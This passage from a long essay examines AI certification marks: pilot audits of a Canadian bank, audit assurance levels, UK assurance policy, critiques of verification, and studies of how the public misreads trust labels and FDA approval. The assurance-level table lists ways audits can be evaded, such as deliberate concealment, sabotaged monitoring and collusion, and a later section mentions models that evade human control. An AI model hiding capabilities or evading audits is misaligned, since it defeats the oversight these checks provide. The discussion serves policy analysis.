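Compensation is easier to audit because the contract, insurance policy and claims records are all documents. But checking them doesn't directly measure accuracy, and the maker of a bad app could offer refunds in the hope that children won't notice the mistakes. Where customers do notice, the offer gives them some information about the app's accuracy. At 96% accuracy, a child who asks 100 questions a month has a 98% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, so the maker in the table would owe refunds to nearly every family. No sensible company would sign that promise, but parents could learn something about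 the app from the terms its maker would accept.

### A bank assessed twice

A Canadian pilot shows how certifying a company differs from certifying a system. In 2023 Canada's national standards body arranged two assessments of ATB Financial, an Alberta bank with nearly 800,000 clients. The accounting firm EY compared the bank's management of AI with a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit membership organisation, assessed one system, "Next Best Conversation", which suggests topics for staff to discuss with customers. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders certify individual AI systems until legislation catches up, and uses a financial-industry pilot as its case study. Ashley Casovan and Var Shankar, who co-wrote the paper, formerly ran the institute, so they are not neutral judges of this approach.

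EY and the bank had the most trouble establishing which AI systems the bank had. According to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024), neither could be sure that the list of models was complete, because staff outside the technical teams build their own models, suppliers deliver software with AI inside, and ordinary business programs acquire AI features. The participants also wondered how to treat an organisation that manages older kinds of AI well but has less experience with generative AI. Even the claim that a company follows its process for "its AI systems" may therefore be too strong, and a careful certifier would limit it to the systems on the company's list.

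Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes the three steps of the institute's assessment of the single system. The institute adapted its criteria to the use, reviewed the bank's answers and supporting documents, and scored them. A partner company, Fairly AI, helped test controls that needed extra expertise. The institute dropped or changed about five of the scheme's roughly 100 questions. The system then received a provisional certificate.

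The bank had picked this system partly because it affects customers directly and carries ethical and reputational risks, but the institute classed it as "low-risk, low agency" and adjusted the required scores to match. Both descriptions may be fair, since a member of staff decides what to say to the customer. But a customer who saw only the institute's name on a certificate would not know which standard the system had met. An honest certificate might read, "In 2023 the institute reviewed evidence about the tool that suggests conversation topics to our staff, using its criteria for low-risk systems." The institute's announcement gives no figure for how good the suggestions were, so it can't support a promise about performance. The certificate would also have to disclose that, according to the announcement, the bank was a member of the institute and had built up its responsible-AI practice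 with the institute's support.

The Standards Council of Canada reports a benefit from the other assessment. The bank filled in the Canadian government's questionnaire on the impact of algorithms before and after EY's work, and its score for reducing risks went up. This is weak evidence that certification improves companies, because it comes from one bank with no comparison group, and EY helped the bank comply, which a certifier would not normally do.

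The council compares the double assessment to medical device regulation, where assurance depends on both the manufacturer's management and the device. A working group of certification experts wants joint certificates for AI that combine the two assessments, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*. Supporters of narrow marks could accept a joint certificate if it reports each finding separately.

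### How sure the auditors are

Two auditors can make the same finding with very different confidence if one spent three weeks with the product and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers to express this difference in confidence. Brundage's co-authors include staff of AIUC and UL Solutions, which sell AI certification.

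| Level | Time and access | What auditors might conclude | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; use of the system from outside, plus some internal information | In three weeks, they found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's workings, internal documents and staff | They reran the company's own tests and got the same results, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
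| 3, high | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Collusion, sabotaged monitoring or tampered hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

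The level describes the audit, not the product. Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Members of the public who see "Level 3" beside a logo could easily mistake it for a grade of the product, so the level should appear in a sentence that explains it.

The audit level also affects what a certifier can say about a test. Auditors at the limited level mostly take the company's statements at face value. They don't confirm for themselves that the system they tested is the one customers get until the moderate level. A certifier that prints "version 4.2 passed" after a limited audit is partly repeating the company's claim about version 4.2, and strictly should say so.

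Brundage and colleagues consider the limited level the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. In January 2026, they expected the moderate level to be achievable by mid-year and thought the high level might follow in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They roughly estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more. A small company with a tutoring app could not afford either, and a cheaper audit would support a weaker claim.

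### Certifying the auditors first

The British government has been similarly cautious. In its 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described AI assurance as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. The three models it considered for raising quality all apply to the people and firms doing the checking, and none would put a mark on an AI product.

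ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) sets out the government's reasoning for choosing between them. Certifying or registering individual professionals would let firms show that their staff are competent, but it needs training providers who have yet to enter the market, and the government thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body. Certifying an assurer's methods, such as performance testing, would bring consistency quickly, but the time and cost of similar schemes in cyber security put many firms off, and the government worried that fixed standards would become outdated. Accrediting whole firms through UKAS, the national accreditation body, would lend them credibility, but there are still few standards to accredit them against. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the government's view that the market is too young to "develop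 generalisable requirements to certify organisations". The government therefore decided to start with professionals and leave the other two models for later, as the law firm Burges Salmon explains.

This order makes sense if one accepts the narrow view, because a strong promise about a product has little support until auditors agree on what a competent check involves. But an auditor's credential only makes the promise she signs more believable. It is not itself one of the five promises.

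There has been slow progress since then. UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and this accreditation would strengthen claims about process. In June 2026 the government announced a consortium led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, whose members include UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. In its first year the consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and a list of the information auditors need from the companies they examine. It has not yet decided whether professionals should receive a certificate or a place on a register.

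The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, now also runs a Centre for AI Measurement, according to *One year on* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The centre's work is most relevant to claims about tests, since users can't compare a score of 96% on one firm's questions with 94% on another's unless somebody standardises the questions. In September 2026, techUK still listed the lack of an agreed skills framework and of a professional body among the sector's problems. It expected professional certification to start with AI auditing. The £11 million innovation fund, due to open in spring, was apparently only then opening for applications.

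### The hurried reader

A father installing a tutoring app for his daughter sees a badge that reads "Version 4.2: 96% on 1,000 maths questions, 3 November 2026". He does not know whether 96% is good, whether he has version 4.2, or whether the questions were anything like her homework. The narrow mark leaves him to judge the app himself, which, according to Knowles and Richards, he lacks the expertise to do. A rival app's "Trusted AI" badge gives him something to act on, and he may well buy that app instead.

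A true but narrow claim can also mislead readers who generalise from it, because the maker usually has a say in what the auditors examine. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. A developer can submit its best-behaved product while a riskier one goes unexamined. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still help with them as part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. A company can guard its public service well but leave the model's files exposed to thieves. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the company as a whole, and they warn that narrow scopes let organisations keep their commitments in form but not in substance.

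Supporters of narrow marks can agree with much of this, because their rule limits only the mark's wording, not the scope of the audit. A certifier who examines a whole company may say more than one who examines a single app, and both should state what they examined.

They reply that the badge can be short enough for a hurried reader, with the detail one tap away. It would carry a few plain words, such as "Maths answers tested", and tapping it would open a short page with the version, the date, the score and the gaps in testing. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that frontier audits have a public summary in a standard form, giving the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, while the full report goes to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. If the company writes the summary, the auditor would confirm that it is fair.

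Linking a badge to a page of audit details works only if the words on the badge accurately describe the audit. If the auditors tested only maths, a badge reading "Safe for children" is misleading even if the linked page explains what they tested. A father who never opens the page still has to guess what "Maths answers tested" leaves out, but he is less likely to be misled than if the badge read "Trusted AI".

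The page behind the badge can be useful even to a user who never opens it, because journalists, consumer groups and rival companies can read it. For example, LGAI Technological Center issued Qualifyze a certificate whose scope text refers to the wrong kind of management system, and anyone who looks it up can spot the mistake. The words "Trusted AI" are too vague to be checked in this way.

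## The case against showing marks to non-experts

If only journalists and consumer groups can use the page behind a badge, the father installing the tutoring app may not need to see the badge. The certifier could give its findings to people trained to read them, and the law could keep the worst apps off the market.

Few researchers or officials argue outright that the public should never see an AI mark. The case against public marks draws mostly on narrower criticisms, such as those of the technical checks behind certificates or of the idea that a product can be safe in itself. Critics of marks also doubt that people read them correctly, that audit results hold up in everyday use, and that certifiers reject enough applicants. The objections below would remain even if these doubts proved unfounded.

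### When the checkable part stands in for the rest

Someone who uses an AI model over the internet can't see which model answers her, so a company could advertise its best model and answer from a cheaper one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes catching this by sampling the traces a model leaves as it computes an answer, because a model that works differently leaves different traces. Producing the proof takes milliseconds, instead of the minutes that earlier cryptographic methods took.

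A proof like this can show that the intended model produced the answer, but that model may still be bad. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) similarly distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets a specific requirement, from assessment, which looks at its performance and its effects on society.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that such checks can do harm. Companies cite trade secrets, privacy and security to keep outsiders away from their systems, so researchers have developed cryptographic and statistical methods that confirm particular claims without full access. These methods require turning a messy question, such as whether a company developed its system responsibly, into something a computer can check. Paris and colleagues argue that this translation relies on shared assumptions that nobody has examined properly, and that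 some of them are fallacies. A dishonest developer can exploit the gap between the original question and the computable one, and people then trust a process that doesn't deserve it.

Their subject is technical proofs, but a certifier makes a similar translation when it turns "trustworthy" into a checklist. In 2021, the European Commission considered a voluntary EU label reading "Trustworthy AI" as an alternative to what became the AI Act. The label's requirements covered data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The Commission left out environmental and social well-being, which its own expert group had recommended, because it found them too vague for a law and too hard to put into practice. That was sensible legal drafting, but shoppers would have seen "Trustworthy AI" on a label that didn't cover either.

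A seal could also change what makers work on. Suppose a tutoring company can spend next month either raising its score on the certifier's questions or finding out why some pupils copy the answers and learn nothing. If the seal depends only on the score, the company will probably work on the score first. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* describes a related problem called "interpretability arbitrage", in which companies produce explanations of their AI that satisfy regulators and their own overseers but leave the underlying decisions unchanged. Its main example is insurance.

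It is unclear how often any of this happens. Paris and colleagues analyse the assumptions behind the methods, which can reveal a loophole but not how many companies use it. They want to rebuild verification with people from other disciplines and with non-technical checks, so they object to marks based on today's methods, not to verification itself.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues make much the same complaint, about systems that "merely perform responsibility", but reach the opposite conclusion. Once there is a mature way to measure benefits, their certificate for results would give the tutoring company a reason to investigate the copying.

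### Safe in whose hands?

A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask her to click a link. The email is ordinary, and the harm is in the linked page, which the AI model that wrote the email never sees. A model that could never help a phisher would therefore have to refuse to write emails. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this case to argue that examining a model alone cannot settle most safety questions.

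Safety engineers have long held a similar view. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites one of them, Nancy Leveson, for the principle that safety emerges from a whole system, including the people who deploy and use it, and never from one component. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records participants' agreement that the same action can be trivial in one place and serious in another. Its example is a robot that spills water in a laboratory or in the home of someone who needs care.

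A chatbot's safety depends largely on who is using it. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises safety tests that ignore who the user is and what they are using the system for. A low-calorie meal plan may suit a healthy adult but endanger a teenager with an eating disorder, and both would see the same mark on the chatbot.

Some critics think no future audit will solve this for products sold for every purpose. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron and recommends building simpler systems that engineers can analyse for many safety-critical settings. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) makes a more philosophical argument. It treats trust in AI as a moral relationship, so a system does not become trustworthy by meeting legal, ethical and technical standards. On this view, no audit could ever justify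 a seal reading "trustworthy", but the argument has little force against a badge reading "96% on 1,000 maths questions", which makes no claim about trust.

The point about context is right, but it is much weaker for some products than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse. They set aside overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, and say that studying models makes sense for understanding those harms. The father with the tutoring app has to worry about wrong answers rather than misuse, and his app has one main use, which a certifier can name and test. He has less reason to accept the objection than someone who asks a general chatbot about both medicines and a tenancy dispute.

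Some dangers also come from the model itself, wherever people use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, separate "downstream" safety, which engineers judge in a context of use, from "upstream" questions such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures work best inside the model and others outside it. A certifier could therefore report something useful about a general chatbot, such as how often it gave bomb-making instructions in tests, without calling it safe for everybody.

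### Leaving it to the shopper

A voluntary mark keeps bad products on the market and leaves customers to avoid them. Even with a mark on the good apps in the tutoring market, a family with $10 a month to spend ends up with a bad one, because a good app costs $14 to provide. If their daughter fails her exam, the maker can point out that the app never had a mark.

The European Commission came close to this argument in 2021. It wrote that voluntary ethical principles could not build enough trust, because the people affected could not enforce them and no outside body had the power to check compliance. It predicted, but had not shown, that users would have more trust in rules they could enforce in court. Its draft label would have put no obligations on organisations using a labelled system, so an employer that bought a labelled CV sorter would have taken on no new duties towards applicants.

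The Commission supported marks in some cases, since the law it proposed extended the CE mark to high-risk AI. Its label would have been voluntary, but public authorities would have checked the companies that joined and could have suspended their labels or fined them for misleading claims.

A ban also hurts the family with $10, because the bad app was worth $5 to them and without it they have no app. When the worst outcome is a poor bargain, a voluntary mark seems fair enough. The objection is much stronger when a product can do serious harm, or when it harms someone who never chose it, such as the job applicant.

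### Several seals, several meanings

The Commission also warned that consumers would need "an extraordinary amount of time" to sort out companies' separate commitments. Denmark had just launched a prototype data-ethics seal, Malta had a voluntary AI certification system, and Spain and Italy were considering certificates of their own. The EU later funded a project, Adra-e, to compare AI trust labels, beginning with the project's *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023).

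Two current marks use the word "ethical" for different things. IEEE's applies it to an AI system, and the Alliance for Audited Media's applies it to a publisher's policies and practices. A reader who knows only one of the marks is likely to misunderstand the other.

Opponents of marks cannot easily stop companies from promoting their own products, because any firm can design a badge or advertise without one. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims that 12 AI developers had published about their models. Using only the information released with the claims, outsiders could directly verify 21%, or about 13. Claims often failed because their wording was vague or the tests were incompletely described. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from developers' model documentation and benchmark reports. It found that 38.1% of all the claims were well supported, but only 26.3% of the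 safety claims. Without certified marks, people would have to rely on statements like these or on brand names, and the Commission expected reliance on brand names to favour large companies.

A single official label could also reduce the clutter. In the Commission's consultation, 50.5% of respondents found voluntary labelling useful for AI that is not high-risk, and 34% disagreed. The European Parliament and ministers from 14 countries also asked for a label. The Commission instead chose voluntary codes of conduct, under which a false claim of compliance counts as an unfair commercial practice. This avoids adding another logo but leaves companies to assess themselves.

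### Minimum rules and expert buyers

Airline passengers don't look for a seal before boarding, because a plane without an airworthiness certificate may not legally fly. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a similar requirement for high-risk AI, with aviation and medicine as its models. Such a requirement protects everybody, including people who would never have noticed a mark.

The Commission's estimates suggest that binding rules would cost makers about as much as a label with the same requirements. For a company that already followed good business practice, the Commission put the extra cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 4%.

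Time is a bigger problem. The Commission proposed its rules in April 2021, and the duties for the listed high-risk uses now start in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. Even then, they will not cover every AI product people choose for themselves. Under the 2021 plan, an ordinary chatbot mainly had to make clear that it was a machine. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* adds that governments regulate when it suits them politically, and calls for independent oversight in the public interest. That is a reason not to rely on law alone, though independent overseers wouldn't necessarily need to show users a mark.

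The other alternative is to write certificates for organisations that employ people who can read them. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* notes that most organisations buy AI rather than build it, which makes purchasing an important point of control. Investors and insurers have also begun to ask for evidence of assurance. A hospital can read the full report in confidence, ask which patients the testers included, and require repeat tests in the contract, so its patients benefit without having to interpret the certificate themselves.

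Showing certification marks only to buyers, and not to the non-experts affected by a system, works best when the buyer suffers if the system fails. A hospital that harms patients may face lawsuits and lose its reputation, but an employer may hardly notice that its CV sorter rejects good applicants. Those applicants would still need a binding rule to protect them.

Many people have no expert to choose AI products for them. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) describes small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria whose owners and staff check AI output themselves before using or sharing it, because it may be out of date or incomplete, it often lacks traceable sources, and they are responsible for the result. One chief executive in the creative-writing industry mostly avoids using AI for facts. People who know their trade can work this way, but a father who has forgotten his geometry can't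 check his daughter's app like this.

### Reasons to wait

Objections based on the state of auditing could weaken as auditing improves, but critics disagree about what has to improve. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) reviews 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including Singapore's AI Verify testing programme. It argues that governments now ask for assurances that tests of a model's behaviour cannot provide, and that evaluators should look inside models as well. In *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), Konrad, Adam and colleagues agree that looking inside models can supply important evidence, but they don't think it should decide whether a system goes into use. They also want to know whether the system's use is properly limited, monitored and accountable. By that standard, a certifier would need to examine each kind of use, even if it understood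 the model perfectly.

The British government is cautious for more practical reasons. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found the quality of existing AI assurance certifications hard to judge, and noted that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. It also warned that certifying auditors' methods too early could suggest a consensus that does not exist. A logo on a consumer product would give that impression to far more people. The department left product certification out of its 2025 roadmap, but said its plans would complement such a scheme if one emerged.

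## What people think a mark means

People form an impression of a logo before they read the page explaining it, and both the broad seal and the narrow mark depend on that impression.

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people in Switzerland for 60 to 90 minutes each and showed them the Digital Trust Label. The group included a waitress, a bike messenger, a retired teacher and five students. All had heard of AI, but none worked with it.

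The label groups its criteria under four headings. For each one, the table lists one requirement and the number of interviewees whose own idea of the heading matched the official definition.

| Heading | Example of a requirement | Matched the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The provider encrypts data in transit | 11 of 12 |
| Data protection | The provider takes responsibility for managing data properly | 9 of 12 |
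| Reliability | The provider safeguards the continuity of the service | 8 of 12 |
| Fair user interaction | The provider treats users equally and does not set prices using their data | 2 of 12 |

Twelve people are too few to show how common a misunderstanding is among the public, but a difference between 11 and 2 is hard to explain by chance. The retired teacher asked "what is fair?" and complained that such terms are subjective. A rejected job applicant may think a fair system is one that interviews the best candidates, which is very different from a rule about prices.

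"Reliability" may cause more harm, because the misunderstanding is harder to notice. Someone who calls a calculator reliable means that its sums are right. The requirement in the table is about keeping the service running, which a chatbot can do while giving wrong answers.

Some interviewees noticed that the label included no measure of accuracy. A psychology student wanted a criterion showing that an AI had been right 99% of the time "rather than 80%". Some warned that a label without such measures could lead to "blind trust". The interviewees noticed the gap during a long conversation about the label, and few users of a real product will ever have one. Another student admitted to often skipping such messages and dismissed the four headings as "all blah blah blah". In the study's survey, only 55% of 302 people agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

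The interviewees worried mainly about what happens to their data, and the label matched their expectations on that subject fairly well. The 2024 criteria partly address the complaint about accuracy by requiring providers to tell users where the AI might be unreliable.

### Who people imagine behind the mark

Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues compared 15 AI experts with 15 lay users for a paper at CHI 2026, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. *Certified AI System = Trustworthy*, an apparently machine-written summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, gives the main results mostly as rankings such as "high" and "low", so the size of the differences is unclear. Lay users tended to see a certificate as a clear sign that they could trust a system. The experts were more sceptical and wanted to know how robust the certification process was.

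Both groups preferred independent organisations as certifiers, and government agencies were also popular. Only one lay user supported certification by private companies. Both groups also thought that high-risk AI needed mandatory certification and testing in real use. People who think certification should include testing in real use may well assume that it does.

*Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), which the British government commissioned from Thinks Insight & Strategy, reports on focus groups with 35 members of the public, who each attended two 90-minute sessions a week apart. Participants understood "certified" better than "accreditation" or "trusted third party". They took it to mean that somebody had checked an AI system, that it had met certain criteria, and that an official body had approved it.

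Most current AI marks do not come from a public authority. SGS, UL Solutions and AIUC are private companies, a kind of certifier that hardly any of the lay users in the CHI study wanted. IEEE and the Alliance for Audited Media are non-profits. When people see an AI mark, they may be picturing something like the British Lion mark on eggs or the Financial Conduct Authority's approval of financial firms, which focus group participants mentioned. The participants did not know how the Financial Conduct Authority evaluates firms and were not very interested in finding out.

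Thinks Insight & Strategy advises the government to promote "the 'who' rather than the 'what'", because people want shortcuts and care more about the certifier than about the process. This is probably good advice for winning trust, but people who go by the certifier's name have to guess what it checked, and a famous name may lead them to assume it checked more than it did. However, the focus groups trusted certification less when the danger was vivid. Many participants who were less confident with technology said they would not trust even a certified self-driving car.

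Participants found "safety testing" clear and highly reassuring, but they suspected that companies did "performance testing" mainly to improve their own products. This is a problem for narrow marks. Some parents may take a badge reading "Maths answers tested" for a sales claim, because it refers to a performance test. "Safety tested" would probably reassure them more, although they would learn less about the app from it.

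Participants also found the phrase "legally compliant" highly reassuring. One said it means "you know they are doing the right thing". But participants thought developers should not be the only reviewers of their own products, because developers want to make a profit. A shopper who knew only that the CE mark concerned legal compliance would probably find it reassuring, but might change her mind on learning that the maker usually checks its own product.

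### What people infer when there is no mark

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria 16 imaginary products, half of them smart fridges and half voice assistants. A quarter had no label, and the rest had a small traffic light lit red, yellow or green for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Participants had learned beforehand that the light showed how far a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. They looked at each product for at least four seconds, then rated how much they trusted it, how acceptable they found it and whether they would use it.

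All three ratings were lowest for products with a red label, higher for yellow and highest for green. Unlabelled products scored about the same as yellow ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their trust in unlabelled products at about 2.5 for fridges and 2.4 for voice assistants. Adding an advertising slogan made no difference.

Participants saw red, yellow and green lights equally often, so the average was yellow, and that was a sensible guess for an unlabelled fridge if they knew nothing else about it. Pfeuffer, however, regards giving an unlabelled product a middling score as a bias, arguing that people had no grounds for it.

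In a real market, how much to trust an unmarked product depends on why it has no mark. Suppose half of all tutoring apps are good and only good ones can get a mark. If one in ten makers of good apps has obtained it, 47% of the unmarked apps are good, so treating them as average is about right. If eight in ten have obtained it, only one unmarked app in six is good, and a parent who treats an unmarked app as average will trust it far too much. A missing mark becomes a stronger warning as more makers of good products obtain one. Few AI products on sale in 2026 have a mark, so a missing one means very little. Pfeuffer also notes that people may assume a product without a yes-or-no mark has simply not gone through certification yet.

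For this reason, Pfeuffer wants the law to require labels with several levels on all AI products, so that nobody has to interpret a missing label. But Pfeuffer thinks that objective criteria for assigning those levels do not yet exist. The experiment had no thresholds behind its colours, and participants did not learn how the seven criteria combined into one light, but the colours still changed their ratings. A label with badly chosen levels could presumably affect people as much as one with well-chosen levels.

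The people who rated their own knowledge of AI highest reacted most strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less. Pfeuffer warns that this pattern may partly reflect ratings that were already near the bottom of the scale. If the pattern is real, a label may be least useful to people who know little about AI, which would weaken the case for a public mark.

People also tend to assume that somebody has already checked the products they use. The British focus groups were relaxed about facial recognition on phones because they assumed well-known brands had tested it. Many people make similar assumptions about medicines and supplements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves prescription drugs one by one, but it allows many over-the-counter drugs onto the market under general rules for their ingredients, and it does not approve dietary supplements at all.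 In a survey by FDA researchers, reported by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, 69.3% of respondents thought the agency approved all over-the-counter drugs. When it came to dietary supplements, 24.9% thought the agency approved them and 24.5% did not know.

These findings suggest that people will not be more careful without a mark, because many will imagine an official check that never took place. A narrow mark at least gives them something true to read, although they may still imagine the official check as well.

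### What Americans think drug approval means

FDA approval resembles a certification mark because the public learns the verdict but rarely sees the evidence. It is also much older and better known than any AI mark, so it can show how well people understand a verdict they have known about for decades. The FDA approves a drug when it believes the benefits outweigh the harms. According to slides on the website of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, approval does not mean that the benefits are large or that doctors know all the serious side effects.

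Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin of Dartmouth Medical School surveyed 2,944 randomly chosen American adults, according to The Dartmouth's *Study finds drug misconceptions* (2011). The survey included four true-or-false statements about the FDA, and Worst Pills, Best Pills, a drug-safety publication from the consumer group Public Citizen, reports their wording and the results. Among respondents, 39% wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Some had similar misconceptions about advertising, with 25% thinking that companies could advertise only extremely effective drugs to consumers, and 17% that they could not advertise drugs with serious side effects.

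About two in five adults in the survey greatly overestimated what drug approval means, almost fifty years after American law began to require evidence that drugs work. In CBS News' *Puzzling pills*, Woloshin said that people with these beliefs "may not get the benefit from drugs they think they're getting". People are unlikely to understand an AI seal that launched last year any better.

Schwartz and Woloshin also tested whether the misunderstanding affected choices. Participants chose between a cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks and one that had only been shown to lower cholesterol. The first was the better choice because lower cholesterol does not always mean better health (Medical Xpress, 2011). Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports that 71% of people who received an explanation chose the better drug, compared with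 59% of those who did not. Adding explicit advice on what to ask a doctor for made no further difference.

Parents cannot tell from the test score on a tutoring app's badge whether the app helps a child learn, and the cholesterol reading has much the same limitation.

Even trained professionals can misunderstand what approval means. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* reports a 2022 survey of 226 American pharmacists. Of those who answered the questions about approval, 91% knew that it typically means the benefits outweigh the harms. Only 58% knew that an approved drug does not have to be as effective as other approved drugs, and 83% were wrong about whether the results had to be statistically or clinically significant. Fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists contacted took part, so the figures may not hold for the whole profession.

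A survey of doctors had a much higher response rate. The Petrie-Flom Center's *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards* (2016) describes how Kesselheim and colleagues put similar questions to specialists and general internists, 60% of whom replied. The answers of these 692 doctors also showed major gaps. When Fischer and colleagues showed their graded label to people who work with AI, several misread its icons. Even a mark meant only for professionals therefore needs a clear statement of what it covers.

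### The misreadings that recur

People can easily mistake a certificate for how an organisation works for a certificate for what it sells. An early example is WebTrust, a seal for online shops. AIUC's partner, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, helped to launch it in 1997. Accountants checked a shop's stated business practices, its handling of orders and its protection of customers' data, but gave no opinion on the quality of the goods. Houston and Taylor in 1999, and Kimery and McCord in 2006, found a gap between what early web seals covered and what shoppers expected of them.

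The British focus groups suggest that explicit wording reduces this mistake but may introduce another. Participants compared "a certified product", "an AI product developed by a certified AI professional" and "an AI product developed by a certified AI company". They liked the last least because they assumed the developers would do the checks themselves. That assumption is wrong for ISO/IEC 42001, where an outside auditor examines the company, but it did make people wary of treating the company's certificate as evidence about the product. If a company prints only "ISO 42001 certified" beside its chatbot's name, the wording gives no such warning.

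People also take a mark that covers one property as approval of the whole product. A woman in the focus groups said she would not use a website without a padlock, because it was "not secure". She was right to avoid it, since the padlock shows that the browser has an encrypted connection to the site, which keeps others from reading a card number on the way. But a fraudster's site can have a padlock too, and participants took such symbols to mean that somebody had checked and approved a service and that it was therefore safe to use. In 2023 Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral icon, partly because people thought the padlock meant that the site itself was trustworthy.

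The traffic-light labels may have a similar effect. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 102 people that used labels covering only data security and privacy. Trust in the imaginary fridges and voice assistants rose with the level on the label, much as it did when an identical light stood for all seven of the Commission's criteria. Pfeuffer takes this to mean both kinds of label work. It could also mean people respond to the colour green without thinking much about what it covers. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different participants and procedures. It is also sensible to trust a secure product somewhat more than an insecure one.

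People can also mistake a past check for a current one. A student in the Swiss interviews thought one could say that the Digital Trust Label "guarantees that work on AI is ongoing". A management assistant supposed there would "perhaps" be random checks. Both were partly right, because the label includes interim checks, but neither ongoing work nor random checks would necessarily mean that anyone has examined the version a user has today.

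In the CHI study, lay users preferred yearly checks after certification, while experts preferred checks whenever the system changed. A yearly check suits a car, which wears out slowly, better than an app that changes every week. Many certifiers check once a year, so their schedule is likely to look reasonable to the public even when it does not suit the product.

Experience with medicines could make this mistake worse. A drug's formula normally stays the same after approval, and serious side effects often emerge only after many people have taken it, so a long record is a reason for confidence. In the Dartmouth survey, the better of two heartburn drugs was the one the FDA had approved eight years earlier. But if a maker keeps changing its AI product, an eight-year-old certificate would describe a system that no longer exists.

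The evidence is weakest for the fourth misreading, in which people take an average result as a prediction of their own. Suppose that over five years, 3 in every 100 people have a heart attack without a drug, and 2 in every 100 have one with it. The FDA could reasonably approve the drug, but 99 of every 100 people who take it would have had the same result without it. Someone who believes that approved drugs are "extremely effective" probably expects to be the one who benefits, but the survey asked about drugs in general, not about what respondents expected for themselves.

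None of the AI studies asked people directly whether they would apply an average score to their own case, but the focus groups provide an indirect clue. Most participants struggled to understand how technology could produce unfair outcomes, for example when it sorts job applications. The exceptions were some participants from ethnic minorities and some who felt confident about how AI works. People who do not expect a system to work worse for some users than for others have little reason to ask whether its average score applies to them.

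## Whether marks lead people to rely on AI too much

A misread mark does harm mainly when it changes what somebody does. A father who thinks "Trusted AI" means the answers are right loses nothing if he still checks his daughter's homework, but if he stops, the family may be relying on answers that nobody has tested.

### Trust that matches performance

Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches what a system can do. Suppose the tutoring app gives the right answer 80% of the time. A father who expects 95% overtrusts it, and one who expects 60% undertrusts it. A badge that raises a father's expectation from 60% to 75% improves his calibration, but one that raises it from 75% to 90% makes it worse. His trust rises by 15 points in both cases, so nobody can tell whether the rise is a problem without knowing how accurate the app is.

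Trust also differs from reliance. A doctor relies on a medical AI when she accepts its predictions, but she may have little trust in it, as *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) points out. Similarly, a job applicant whose CV goes through an AI system may rely on it without trusting it, because the employer chose to use it.

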